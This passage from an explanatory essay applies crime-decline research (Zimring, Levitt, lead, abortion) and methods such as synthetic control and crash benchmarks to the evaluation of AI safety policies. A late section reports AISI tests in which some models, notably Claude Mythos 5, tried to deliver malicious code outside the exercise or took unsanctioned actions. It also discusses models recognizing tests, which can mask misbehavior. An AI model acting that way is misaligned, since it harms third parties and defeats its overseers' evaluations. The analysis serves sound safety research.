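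| CompStat | Probably effective | The same, and too new for evidence from elsewhere |
| Gun programs | Probably effective | Success in Chicago, with a different method |
| Aggressive stops and misdemeanor arrests | Unknown | Long history without strong evidence |
| "Zero tolerance" | Not implemented | A slogan that nobody defined |
| Broken windows | Not implemented | The city concentrated on its worst areas |

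Zimring's grade for CompStat is generous. The size and persistence of the decline are evidence for the whole package of policing changes, including the aggressive stops. Zimring treats the two differently because CompStat was new, while aggressive patrol had been used for decades without being shown to work. That is a sensible reason to expect more of CompStat, but it doesn't come from New York's crime figures.

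### An 80 percent fall against a 40 percent fall

Crime fell by about 80 percent in New York and about 40 percent in the country as a whole, so Zimring attributes about half of the city's decline to whatever was reducing crime everywhere. That share depends on the scale used to compare the two declines.

Take 100 crimes in 1990. The national trend alone would have left 60, and New York ended with 20. In percentage points, the national causes removed 40 and the local causes removed another 40, so each gets half. But the local causes had only 60 crimes left to work on, and they removed two-thirds of them, while the national causes removed two-fifths of the original 100. Logarithms compare these proportional cuts directly:

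ln(0.20) = ln(0.60) + ln(0.333)

−1.61 = −0.51 − 1.10

On this scale the local causes account for 1.10 of 1.61, or 68 percent.

The split in percentage points also depends on which causes are assumed to act first. If the local causes had acted first, they would have cut crime from 100 to 33 and the national causes would have removed only 13 more, making the local share 83 percent instead of 50. The logarithmic share is 68 percent in either order, so it is the better measure of how strong the causes were. Given that the national decline was happening anyway, the number of crimes New York avoided because of its local advantage is still 40 out of every 100.

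The same choice arises whenever a developer introduces a safeguard alongside a better AI model. If the new model on its own would have cut harmful answers by 40 percent, and the two together cut them by 80 percent, the developer can truthfully credit the safeguard with half of the fall or two-thirds of it.

### Why a study of 95 cities found no clear difference

Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005), in *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, tested three cities' claims to have reduced homicide against trends in the 95 largest US cities. The programs were New York's CompStat, Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which targeted gang violence, and Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which sent gun cases to federal courts, where sentences were longer. The researchers fitted a growth curve to each city's homicides from 1992 to 2001 and controlled for conditions associated with violence,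 such as unemployment and low income.

New York's homicide trend did not differ significantly from that of other large cities. Boston's homicides seemed to fall faster than elsewhere but were too few to support a strong conclusion. Richmond's homicides fell significantly faster after Project Exile began, although Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that the effect may have been small.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Zimring comes from what each study measured. Zimring followed seven types of crime until 2009, and New York improved relative to the other cities as much in the second period as in the first. Rosenfeld and colleagues stopped in 2001, before most of the second period. They also studied only homicide, for which Zimring's own estimate of the police effect is about half as large as for robbery, burglary and car theft.

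According to Berk, the model controlled for the number of police per resident, which removes any effect of the 9,000 extra officers. Zimring's estimate includes that effect. Controlling for police numbers is appropriate for judging CompStat on its own, but it makes the result a poor guide to whether the police as a whole reduced crime.

Finally, a difference can be large without being statistically significant. When only one city has the policy, the test depends on how much the other cities differ from one another. Suppose homicide falls by 5 percent a year in a typical city, and most cities' yearly trends are within four percentage points of that. A city with a fall of 10 percent a year would not stand out much, because quite a few others would do as well without the policy. Yet after nine years it would have nearly 40 percent fewer homicides than a typical city that started at the same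 level. Such a gap could have arisen without the policy, but it would be wrong to conclude from the test that there was no gap. In Richmond, by contrast, the difference was significant but may have been small.

Berk suspects that the finding for New York partly reflects a lack of statistical power, because the model contains many overlapping predictors. He also objects that the basic version of the model treats killings as independent of one another, which would seem to rule out revenge, and assumes that a policy has the same effect in every city. He recommends randomized experiments or strong natural ones, and advises researchers who have neither, and no convincing analysis of existing data, to drop the question. His criticisms of the model are persuasive, but if scholars follow his advice, the mayor's comparison may be the only one the public sees, because officials claim credit whether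 or not scholars publish.

### Los Angeles, Chicago and other countries

Greenberg, whose precinct study found no effect of misdemeanor arrests on violence, notes that San Diego and Los Angeles had reductions similar to New York's. Mother Jones' *New Study Finds NYC's Crime Drop a Mystery. Is It?* quotes him and adds declines in cities in Canada, Britain, Germany, Australia and Finland. Broken windows policing in New York cannot have reduced crime in Finland, so at least one other cause must have reduced crime in many places.

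Baumer and Wolff (2014), in *Evaluating Contemporary Crime Drop(s) in America*, made the wider comparison systematically. They argue that people have exaggerated how unusual New York was, and that researchers should divide the decline into a global part and a local part before trying to explain either. Krivo (2014), in *Placing the Crime Decline in Context*, agrees that New York's decline was not particularly unusual in size among US cities. Neither view rules out a local police effect. If crime had fallen 40 percent worldwide, that would explain 40 percentage points of New York's decline, and any further decline would need another explanation.

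The choice of comparison cities therefore determines how much of New York's decline is left to explain. Kelling and Bratton later compared New York's murder rate, which had fallen to less than a sixth of its 1994 level, with the national rate, which had halved. Mother Jones' *Is Broken Windows a Broken Theory of Crime?* objects that crime had risen more in big cities than in small ones and then fell more, so any large city should have had a steeper decline than the national average. In its charts, New York did no better than Chicago, Dallas or Los Angeles. Zimring avoids this problem by comparing only the largest cities.

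Chicago, once a counterexample, later became the best evidence for the other side. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, show that murder rates in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago stayed close together for most of a century, apart from Prohibition, and peaked at similar levels in the early 1990s. This is an unusually strong record of parallel movement. Murder then fell by 80 to 90 percent in New York and Los Angeles, while Chicago's rate had nearly returned to its early-1990s level by the time of the study. New York's advantage is therefore close to zero if the comparison is Los Angeles, and almost the entire decline if it is Chicago.

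Poverty doesn't explain the divergence, because poverty fell most in Chicago. Kapustin and colleagues also don't find that New York or Los Angeles had more police resources, and all three departments claimed to follow much the same strategy. They suspect that the quality of management made the difference. In Chicago, CompStat meetings were less regular and less detailed than in New York, and the top leaders did not always attend. This is plausible, but many other explanations are possible with only three cities, and Chicago may have had problems of its own that made it a poor comparison for New York.

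### If other cities copied New York

CompStat spread to police departments across the country. If it worked, it reduced crime in the comparison cities too, and subtracting their decline from New York's removes part of the effect researchers are looking for.

Suppose a national cause lowers crime by 30 points everywhere, and new policing lowers it by another 30 in cities that adopt it fully. Crime falls by 60 points in New York, which adopts it fully, and by 45 in other cities, which adopt a version half as effective. The difference-in-differences estimate of the policing's effect is then 15 points instead of 30, and it would be zero if the other cities had also adopted the policing fully.

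Copying can explain only part of the crime decline in other cities, because the national decline had begun before New York introduced CompStat in 1994. Other departments also needed time to copy it, so copying should have distorted the comparison least in the mid-1990s and more later. Yet New York's advantage was no smaller after 2000. Perhaps the other cities copied badly, as Kapustin and colleagues' description of Chicago suggests, or perhaps something else kept New York ahead.

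Los Angeles is the hardest case to classify. Its crime decline matched New York's, but Bratton ran its police department from 2002 to 2009. It is a fair comparison city for the 1990s. After 2002 it is closer to a second test of New York's policing ideas, and Zimring counts it as preliminary confirmation that police matter. Anyone who uses the whole period has to decide whether to treat Los Angeles as a comparison city or a second test, and that choice changes the result.

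### Comparison groups for AI

AI has no equivalent of the 95 large cities, because a few developers supply most of the chatbots people use and tend to release each new model in most of the world at once. Some groups could still stand in for the untreated cities, depending on the policy.

Other AI developers could serve as the comparison. If one company adds a safeguard and its rival does not, the rival's incident rate should reflect shared changes such as press attention and the spread of a new trick for getting around the rules. But a scandal at one company puts pressure on all of them, and they quickly adopt each other's published techniques, so the rival may soon have a similar safeguard. General gains in capability cancel out only if both companies get them at the same time. If the first company releases a better model in the same month as its safeguard, the difference between the two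 companies' incident rates will include the effects of both changes.

Users also move between chatbots far more easily than robbers move between cities. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 harmful conversations a week, and a filter on the first drives 20 of them to the second. The counts become 80 and 120. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the filter prevented 40 harmful conversations, but the total is still 200.

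**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and run these models, and a copy stays the same unless somebody modifies it. If an unmodified copy's rate of harmful answers changes, the users or their requests must have changed. But this rate is hard to measure because nobody collects the conversations from all the separate copies. Some users also deliberately remove the safeguards, and people who run their own models are unlikely to resemble ordinary chatbot users.

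**Countries.** A law that applies in Europe but not in the United States most resembles a policy adopted by one city. However, a developer may find it easier to change its product everywhere than to maintain two versions. An effective law would then lower the incident rate in both places, and the comparison would find no effect. If the law also requires companies to report incidents, it will raise the recorded number only where it applies, and might look harmful. Comparing countries is more useful for measures that companies adopt only where the law requires them, such as age checks, and for harms that are counted the same way in both places.

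If a developer launches a filter in English first, Spanish conversations with the same model in the same month could serve as a comparison, since they would share almost everything except the filter. The comparison fails if the safeguard is trained into the model, because what a model learns in one language partly carries over to others. It also requires the developer's own logs, because the news databases cover English much better than other languages.

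**Products that get the safeguard later** are usually the best choice, because the company, the model and the method of counting can all be the same. Suppose a developer adds a filter to its phone app in January, its website in March and its service for businesses in May. Economists call this staggered adoption. In February, the website and the business service can both serve as comparisons for the app. In April, only the business service can. One drop in January could be a coincidence, but three drops that each follow the filter's arrival are much harder to attribute to an outside event.

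When adoption is staggered, the app is a misleading comparison for the website in March if the filter is still getting more effective on the app. Subtracting the app's continuing improvement would make the filter look too weak on the website. The analyst should compare each product only with those that have not received the filter yet, which is no longer possible by May because every product has it.

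If no single product makes a good comparison, a weighted mixture of products may do better. In this method, called synthetic control, researchers choose the weights so that the mixture's record before the policy matches that of the product the policy applied to.

| Harmful answers per million | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4, after the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated product A | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
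| Untreated product B | 50 | 56 | 62 | 68 |
| Half A, half B | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| Product with the safeguard | 40 | 44 | 48 | 45 |

The average of A and B matches the treated product exactly for three quarters, although neither resembles it alone. That average then predicts 52, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 7. Three quarters are too few to rule out a chance match, and a real application would need longer records from more products.

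Kapustin and colleagues used several such methods to evaluate new police management centers in Chicago. The police had put the centers in the districts with the most gun violence and the largest recent increases, just after homicides in the city had risen by 60 percent, so mean reversion could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the centers. The researchers looked for the method that best predicted crime in the years before the centers opened, then applied it to the months afterward. They estimated that shootings and violent felonies fell by 32 percent in the first month and by 21 percent over the first three. They disclose that their own research center helped run the program. Because Chicago has only 22 police districts, they had to construct artificial ones by resampling to judge how unusual the result was. An analyst of AI products would usually have even fewer units to compare.

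### Waymo and human drivers

Robotaxis have the most developed comparison group of any AI system, since human drivers use the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company publishes its rate of injury crashes, regardless of fault, next to an estimated rate for human drivers.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
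|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance can't explain the gap, even with a count that small. A 95 percent interval around three extends to about nine, which would still be some 85 percent below the benchmark.

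The benchmark is more open to dispute. Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold, so the reduction in each city depends mostly on the human rate. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

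Even the choice of unit can change the answer. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it has to use the second figure as its benchmark for human drivers. Looser comparisons can mislead, as Abraham and colleagues show with their own count from news reports. It gives 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, slightly lower than the national figure they cite of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. They warn against treating this as a better safety record, because the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles are only those driven in California.

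The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. They judged by hand which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept only those, 22 percent of the total. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

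IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4 percent higher. The 35 percent reduction in San Francisco is much smaller than Waymo's 90 percent, partly because Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's. IIHS may also understate the reduction, since people often fail to report crashes that they should.

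The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published before the IIHS study, conceded that the evidence would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo. The IIHS result largely meets that objection. Insurance records also favor Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with new cars matters because modern safety equipment could otherwise have explained some of Waymo's advantage.

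Crashes involving driverless cars appear less severe partly because many of the cars have no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 percent of driverless cars that crashed were empty. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless-car crashes Jang compared and 66 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, so occupancy explains about 42 percent of the gap. Sparing a driver from injury is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Jang compared the mix of crashes, not their rate per mile, so the 42 percent does not apply to Waymo's 82 percent reduction.

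Jang also found signs that companies describe their crashes favorably. In 26 crashes, structured data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. A language model given only the companies' written accounts identified seven of them. Relying on those accounts poses a milder version of the problem with crime reports that precinct commanders controlled.

The sharpest dispute is over which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that a robotaxi would replace a professional driver, not an average one. They reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire fleet (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). Waymo had three such crashes nationwide, and the for-hire fleet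 had 16 in the city.

The number was never strong evidence. If Waymo's true rate had equaled the fleet's, the expected count would have been two crashes, and chance would produce three or more about a third of the time. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller 2026) explains that one of the three involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars and killed someone in another vehicle, which then bumped the Waymo. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for a comparison with for-hire drivers. That comparison makes sense if the policy question is whether to replace taxis. Waymo replies that no public data give both crashes and mileage for these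 drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

All of these studies compare the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. They don't test whether a particular safety policy made Waymo's cars safer. Other robotaxi fleets would be the natural comparison for that, but their operators must report crashes and not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers can't compare companies without mileage data.

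Comparison with human drivers can still help separate better driving from easier streets. Waymo previously gave its injury crash rate in San Francisco as 0.88 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 7.91. The latest figures are 0.67 and 6.71, so Waymo's rate has fallen by 24 percent and the benchmark by 15 percent. If the benchmark fell because Waymo now drives more in safer parts of the area, the change of streets accounts for more than half of Waymo's apparent improvement. Relative to people driving in the same places, its rate fell by only about 10 percent. Both sets of figures are averages over all the miles driven up to that point, so they would understate any recent improvement. The 10 percent also combines the effects of software updates and everything else Waymo changed.

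## Other causes that changed at the same time

Comparing New York with other cities removes the effect of any cause that lowered crime equally everywhere, but it doesn't identify those causes or remove the full effect of causes that were stronger in New York. Researchers have proposed many causes. In *10 not entirely crazy theories explaining the great crime decline* (2014), The Marshall Project put ten of them to three leading researchers and reported that nobody could agree on which were right.

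Supporters of the police often argued by ruling out other explanations for the crime decline. A December 2001 Wall Street Journal editorial, which Harcourt and Ludwig quote, declared that low unemployment, declining crack use and a smaller share of young men did not stand up to scrutiny as explanations. This kind of argument works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and the editorial left out imprisonment, childhood lead exposure and legal abortion.

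### Levitt's accounting

The usual starting point is Levitt (2004), *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s*, which estimated how much each possible cause contributed to the decline. Levitt multiplied estimates of how strongly crime responds to each factor by how much that factor had changed nationally. For example, he estimated that 10 percent more police officers means about 4 percent less crime. US police forces grew by about 14 percent, so he attributed a 5.5 percent reduction in crime to that growth.

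| Factor | Homicide | Violent crime | Property crime | Levitt's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prisoners | −12% | −12% | −8% | High |
| Legal abortion | −10% | −10% | −10% | Medium |
| More police | −5.5% | −5.5% | −5.5% | Medium |
| Fading crack trade | −6% | −3% | 0 | Low |
| Better police strategies | −1% | −1% | −1% | Low |
| More executions | −1.5% | 0 | 0 | Medium |
| Age structure | 0 | −2% | −5% | High |
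| Strong economy | 0 | 0 | −2% | High |
| Total | −36% | −33.5% | −31.5% | |
| Recorded change | −43% | −34% | −29% | |

Levitt's estimates for violent crime add up to within a percentage point of the recorded fall, but he concedes that the same factors explain the rises and falls of the previous two decades much less well. His table also omits lead, and adding a lead estimate of any size would push the total for violent crime past the recorded fall.

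Slate Star Codex's *How Likely Are Multifactorial Trends?* questions explanations that combine many causes. If ten independent trends each caused a tenth of the decline, it would be quite a coincidence that all ten reduced crime in the same years. If each were equally likely to push crime up or down, the chance of all ten pushing it down would be 1 in 1,024. This objection applies less to Levitt, who attributes over 80 percent of his total for violent crime to prisons, abortion and police numbers. Two of those three also depended on crime, since governments built prisons and hired officers because crime had been high.

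### What New York's own records rule out

A cause can explain why crime fell further in New York than elsewhere only if that cause changed more in New York, a requirement that rules out several candidates.

**Imprisonment** could reduce crime by keeping offenders off the street and by deterring others. Levitt estimates that it was the largest single cause of the national decline, and an article on crime and the recession from the Manhattan Institute also attributes a quarter or more of the decline to it. The main weakness of this explanation is that a state that already locks up its most dangerous offenders gains less from each additional prisoner. Partly for this reason, the Brennan Center's *What Caused the Crime Decline?* attributes only about 6 percent of the fall in property crime during the 1990s to imprisonment and finds no effect on violent crime.

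Whichever estimate is right, more imprisonment cannot explain why crime fell more in New York than in the rest of the country. While the number of US prisoners grew by half in the 1990s, Zimring found that the city's incarceration rate rose by only 15 percent in the first seven years. The rate was below its 1990 level by 2000 and 28 percent below it by 2007. If Levitt's 12 percent estimate scales with the increase in prisoners, imprisonment lowered violent crime in New York by less than 4 percent. Accounting for prisons therefore makes the city's larger decline harder to explain.

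The 28 percent figure does not rule out every effect of punishment, because crime fell much faster than the number of prisoners. If serious crime was down by 75 percent in 2007, the city had nearly three times as many prisoners per crime as in 1990, and a potential robber might have noticed the higher risk. But the figure does rule out the idea that New York became safer by removing more people from the streets. As further evidence, Zimring reports that the share of the city's released prisoners who were convicted again within three years fell by 64 percent after 1990. These people were free and committing fewer crimes, or at least getting caught for fewer.

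**More police officers** can deter offenders by being visible and can arrest more of them. Cities tend to hire officers when crime is rising, so a simple comparison makes police look harmful. Researchers avoid this problem by studying hiring that had some other cause, such as an approaching election. New York's force grew much more than the country's. Levitt put its growth at about 45 percent. At his rate of 4 percent less crime for every 10 percent more officers, that implies a reduction of 18 percent, or 12 to 13 points more than in the country as a whole. This would be over half of Zimring's average advantage of 21 points for New York in the 1990s. But the force later shrank by 19 percent, which at the same rate should have raised crime by about 8 percent relative to other cities, and New York's advantage in that period was just as large.

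**The crack trade** is the hardest cause to separate from policing. Dealers who could not take a dispute to court settled it with guns, and the guns spread to other young men in the neighborhood. Killings should have fallen as the market matured and dealers stopped fighting over territory. In New York, drug-related killings did fall by 90 percent from their peak. But Zimring found no comparable fall in drug use, as measured by overdose deaths, hospital discharges and the drug tests of men arrested in Manhattan. Cocaine use among the young dropped only in the late 1990s. *Measuring Crack Cocaine and Its Impact* (Fryer, Heaton and colleagues, 2013) found much the same nationally. By its index, crack was still at 60 to 75 percent of its peak in 2000, but it no longer brought as much violence.

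The violence of the drug trade therefore declined more than the trade itself. That could have happened without the police, as dealers grew older or moved from street corners to pagers and private apartments. But the police may have caused it, since Zimring rates closing open-air drug markets as an effective tactic. Controlling for drug killings may then remove part of the effect of policing, while not controlling for them may credit the police with the natural end of a drug epidemic. Citywide data cannot show which mistake is worse.

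**The economy and age structure** are easier to assess. A strong job market gives people an alternative to crime, and studies find that property crime rises slightly with unemployment. But according to the Manhattan Institute article, the crime rate also fell in 2009 and 2010, when consumer confidence had collapsed. Young men commit a large share of crimes, so an aging population should have fewer, but the age structure of the United States changed too slowly in the 1990s to matter much. Zimring compared New York with national trends and showed that neither explanation can account for the city's larger decline in crime.

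### Childhood lead and legal abortion

Lead and abortion differ from the other causes because they preceded their supposed effect by about twenty years. Lead damages the parts of a child's brain that control impulses, and US children breathed in much less of it after refiners began removing it from gasoline in the 1970s. Legal abortion reduced the number of children born to parents who did not want them or could not look after them, and such children are more likely to get into trouble later. On either theory, a less crime-prone generation reached its late teens around 1990.

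The best early evidence on lead came from differences in how fast US states phased out leaded gasoline, a policy that was not adopted to fight crime. Reyes (2007), in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*, estimated that falling exposure cut violent crime by about 56 percent. That is far more than the whole recorded decline, so other factors would have had to push violent crime up. Later work makes this estimate look much too high. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The lead-crime hypothesis*, combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that journals had tended to publish the larger effects. After correcting for this, they attributed between 7 and 28 percent of the US fall in homicide to lead, which is still a substantial share.

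The evidence for the abortion theory has been more disputed. Donohue and Levitt's 2001 study found that crime fell earlier in the five states, including New York, that legalized abortion before the Supreme Court did so nationally in 1973, and fell further in states with more abortions. Foote and Goetz (2008), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, found that a programming error had left out controls that Donohue and Levitt said they had included. When Foote and Goetz restored the controls and used arrests per person instead of total arrests, the effect on violent crime disappeared. Donohue and Levitt acknowledged the error but found an effect again when they used better abortion data.

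The 2001 study also predicted that crime would keep falling as more people born after legalization reached adulthood. Such predictions are rare in this debate. *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime over the Last Two Decades*, the 2020 follow-up, found that crime fell more from 1997 to 2014 in states with more abortions, and estimated that legalization had lowered crime by about 20 percent over those years. This is real support, because the new data could have contradicted the prediction. It is less persuasive because the states with many abortions also differed in other lasting ways, such as having had the worst crack epidemics.

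New York legalized abortion in 1970 and had one of the highest abortion rates in the country, so legalized abortion, unlike imprisonment, could help explain why crime fell more there than elsewhere. Levitt argued that abortion and the larger police force together left little of New York's decline to be explained by new police tactics.

Lead and abortion are plausible causes of a slow decline lasting decades, but they are poor explanations for New York's break in 1994. Murders there fell by 40 percent between 1993 and 1995. If all murderers were aged 15 to 29, spread evenly over those 15 ages, younger people would replace only two of the 15 age groups in two years. Murders would then fall by 13 percent, even if the newcomers never killed anybody. They might fall faster if having fewer young killers also led to fewer revenge killings by older men.

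### More capable AI models

Besides safety policy, general progress in AI could also explain a fall in the incident rate. A more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes, follows instructions better and more often detects that a user is in distress.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the apparent progress in safety might be progress in general capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Squaring this gives 0.64, so nearly two-thirds of the variation between models on those benchmarks was associated with capability. A developer could therefore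 have reported steady progress on both without doing any safety work, as long as its models became more capable.

More capable models did worse on another benchmark, which gives better safety scores to models with less hazardous knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark*, a 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy. It first established what a model treats as true, then pressured the model to assert something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The size and even the direction of the capability effect therefore depend on the harm, so an analyst cannot use one standard adjustment for better models.

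In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found capable models behaving worse. The research followed an incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a hacking test. AISI says the incident, which is the subject of *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), was serious even though it caused no real-world harm. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises with a permitted target and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

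| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that greater capability was part of the reason. When Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and a more skilled model would overcome more of those. The 8 percent figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because 89 percent of its runs included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results.

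Capability also changes what people let a model do. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle factor depends on automation, because a person who checks the output can stop a mistake before it does damage. Suppose a better model fails half as often, but its owner responds by removing most of the human checks, which makes each failure three times as likely to cause harm. Expected loss then rises by 50 percent. Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, where a configuration error in 2012 cost $440 million in 45 minutes because the trading orders went out automatically. Their argument is theoretical and has no incident data behind it, but it shows why fewer errors on a benchmark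 need not mean fewer incidents. If better models make fewer mistakes while automation makes those mistakes more harmful, a safety policy could be preventing harm even if the incident rate doesn't fall.

### Models that recognize a test

The Claude results in the table above look like a great success for safety training. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 percent with Mythos 5 to 1 percent or less with the newer models. AISI ran each of these models 300 to 500 times, so chance cannot explain the drop. The newest model tested, Opus 5.5, also never attacked when the researchers replayed the original incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 kept attacking even after they added 16 pieces of information showing that the target was a real and unrelated person.

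But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2 percent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified it 45 percent of the time as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Newer Claude models did both far more often. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers earlier Claude models, calls this problem evaluation awareness.

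Anthropic's training may have made the models less willing to attack people. It may instead have made them better at noticing tests, while leaving them willing to attack in situations that did not look like one. The numbers in the table would be the same either way, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks at a fixed rate otherwise. For Mythos 5, which voiced suspicion in 2 percent of runs, that rate would be about 61 percent. For the second reading to explain the whole drop, Opus 5 would have to be just as willing to attack but suspect a test in more than 98 percent of its runs, which would bring its overall rate down to 1 percent. If it suspected a test in only half of its runs, it would attack in 2 percent of the others, a large improvement on Mythos 5's 61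 percent.

This makes better alignment a likely part of the explanation, but not a certain one, because a model may suspect a test and act on that suspicion without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The gap between Mythos 5's 2 percent and 45 percent shows that a model can identify a test when asked without having mentioned it before. The newer models mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, but a model that had recognized the test could be expected to give the same reasons as a well-behaved one.

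Anthropic favors the first reading. In its September 2026 assessment of four similar incidents in its own tests, it reported that biased reasoning had become rarer across its production models, probably because of updated training. This is a hypothesis from the company that did the training, though the company had access to details that AISI lacked.

Simulations can also overstate misbehavior, because a model may attack more freely when it treats its surroundings as fake than it would in real use. The 60 percent figure is also not an incident rate, since each exercise began with a record of failed attempts that gave the model more reason to take an improper shortcut. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's original tests, which had a real internet connection. This makes safety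 policies harder to evaluate, because training could lower measured misbehavior from 60 percent to zero without reducing incidents outside the laboratory.

### Changes in requests, users and lawsuits

The rate of harm can also fall because people start using AI for different things. Suppose personal conversations about health and relationships lead to 200 harmful answers per million, and requests for help with code lead to 10. If personal conversations drop from 30 to 10 percent of the total and code requests make up the rest, the overall rate falls from 67 to 29 per million, a reduction of 57 percent, although neither kind of conversation has become safer.

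An analyst with access to the logs can correct for this by calculating the rate for each kind of conversation and combining the rates in the old proportions. In the example, the corrected rate would still be 67. Even a small correction is worth making, because the mix of requests does change. OpenAI and academic economists reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of consumer use in about a year. That shift may have raised the average risk, in which case an uncorrected rate would understate the benefit of a safeguard.

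Users also learn to check for errors. Someone who has received an invented legal citation will probably check the next one, so the same error causes less harm. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing people in their first week with people who have used a chatbot for a year. If harm per conversation has fallen only among experienced users, learning is the likelier cause, and if it has fallen equally among beginners, the product has probably improved. The comparison is imperfect because people who had a bad experience may have stopped using chatbots, and because the beginners of 2026 differ from the technology enthusiasts who tried chatbots first.

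Misuse can move elsewhere too. If a developer blocks requests for fraudulent emails, some fraudsters will switch to a rival chatbot or to a model they run on their own computers. The developer's incident rate then falls even if the number of victims does not. Counts of the harm itself, such as fraud reports to banks, are more useful here than any company's logs.

Lawsuits are the hardest of these causes to separate from policy because they often lead to it. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November. A California law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who compares harm to teenagers in 2025 and 2026 may credit the law with a change that the lawsuits caused. The company may also have acted partly because of the law, which the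 governor had signed two weeks before the announcement.

How to treat a lawsuit depends on whether the question is about the age limit or the law. If a lawsuit leads a company to set an age limit and the limit prevents harm, the limit worked, whatever the company's motive. The lawsuit is a confounder only if it also lowered harm in some other way, for example by frightening parents into taking the app off their children's phones. Evaluating the law is harder, because one has to guess what companies would have done under the threat of lawsuits alone.

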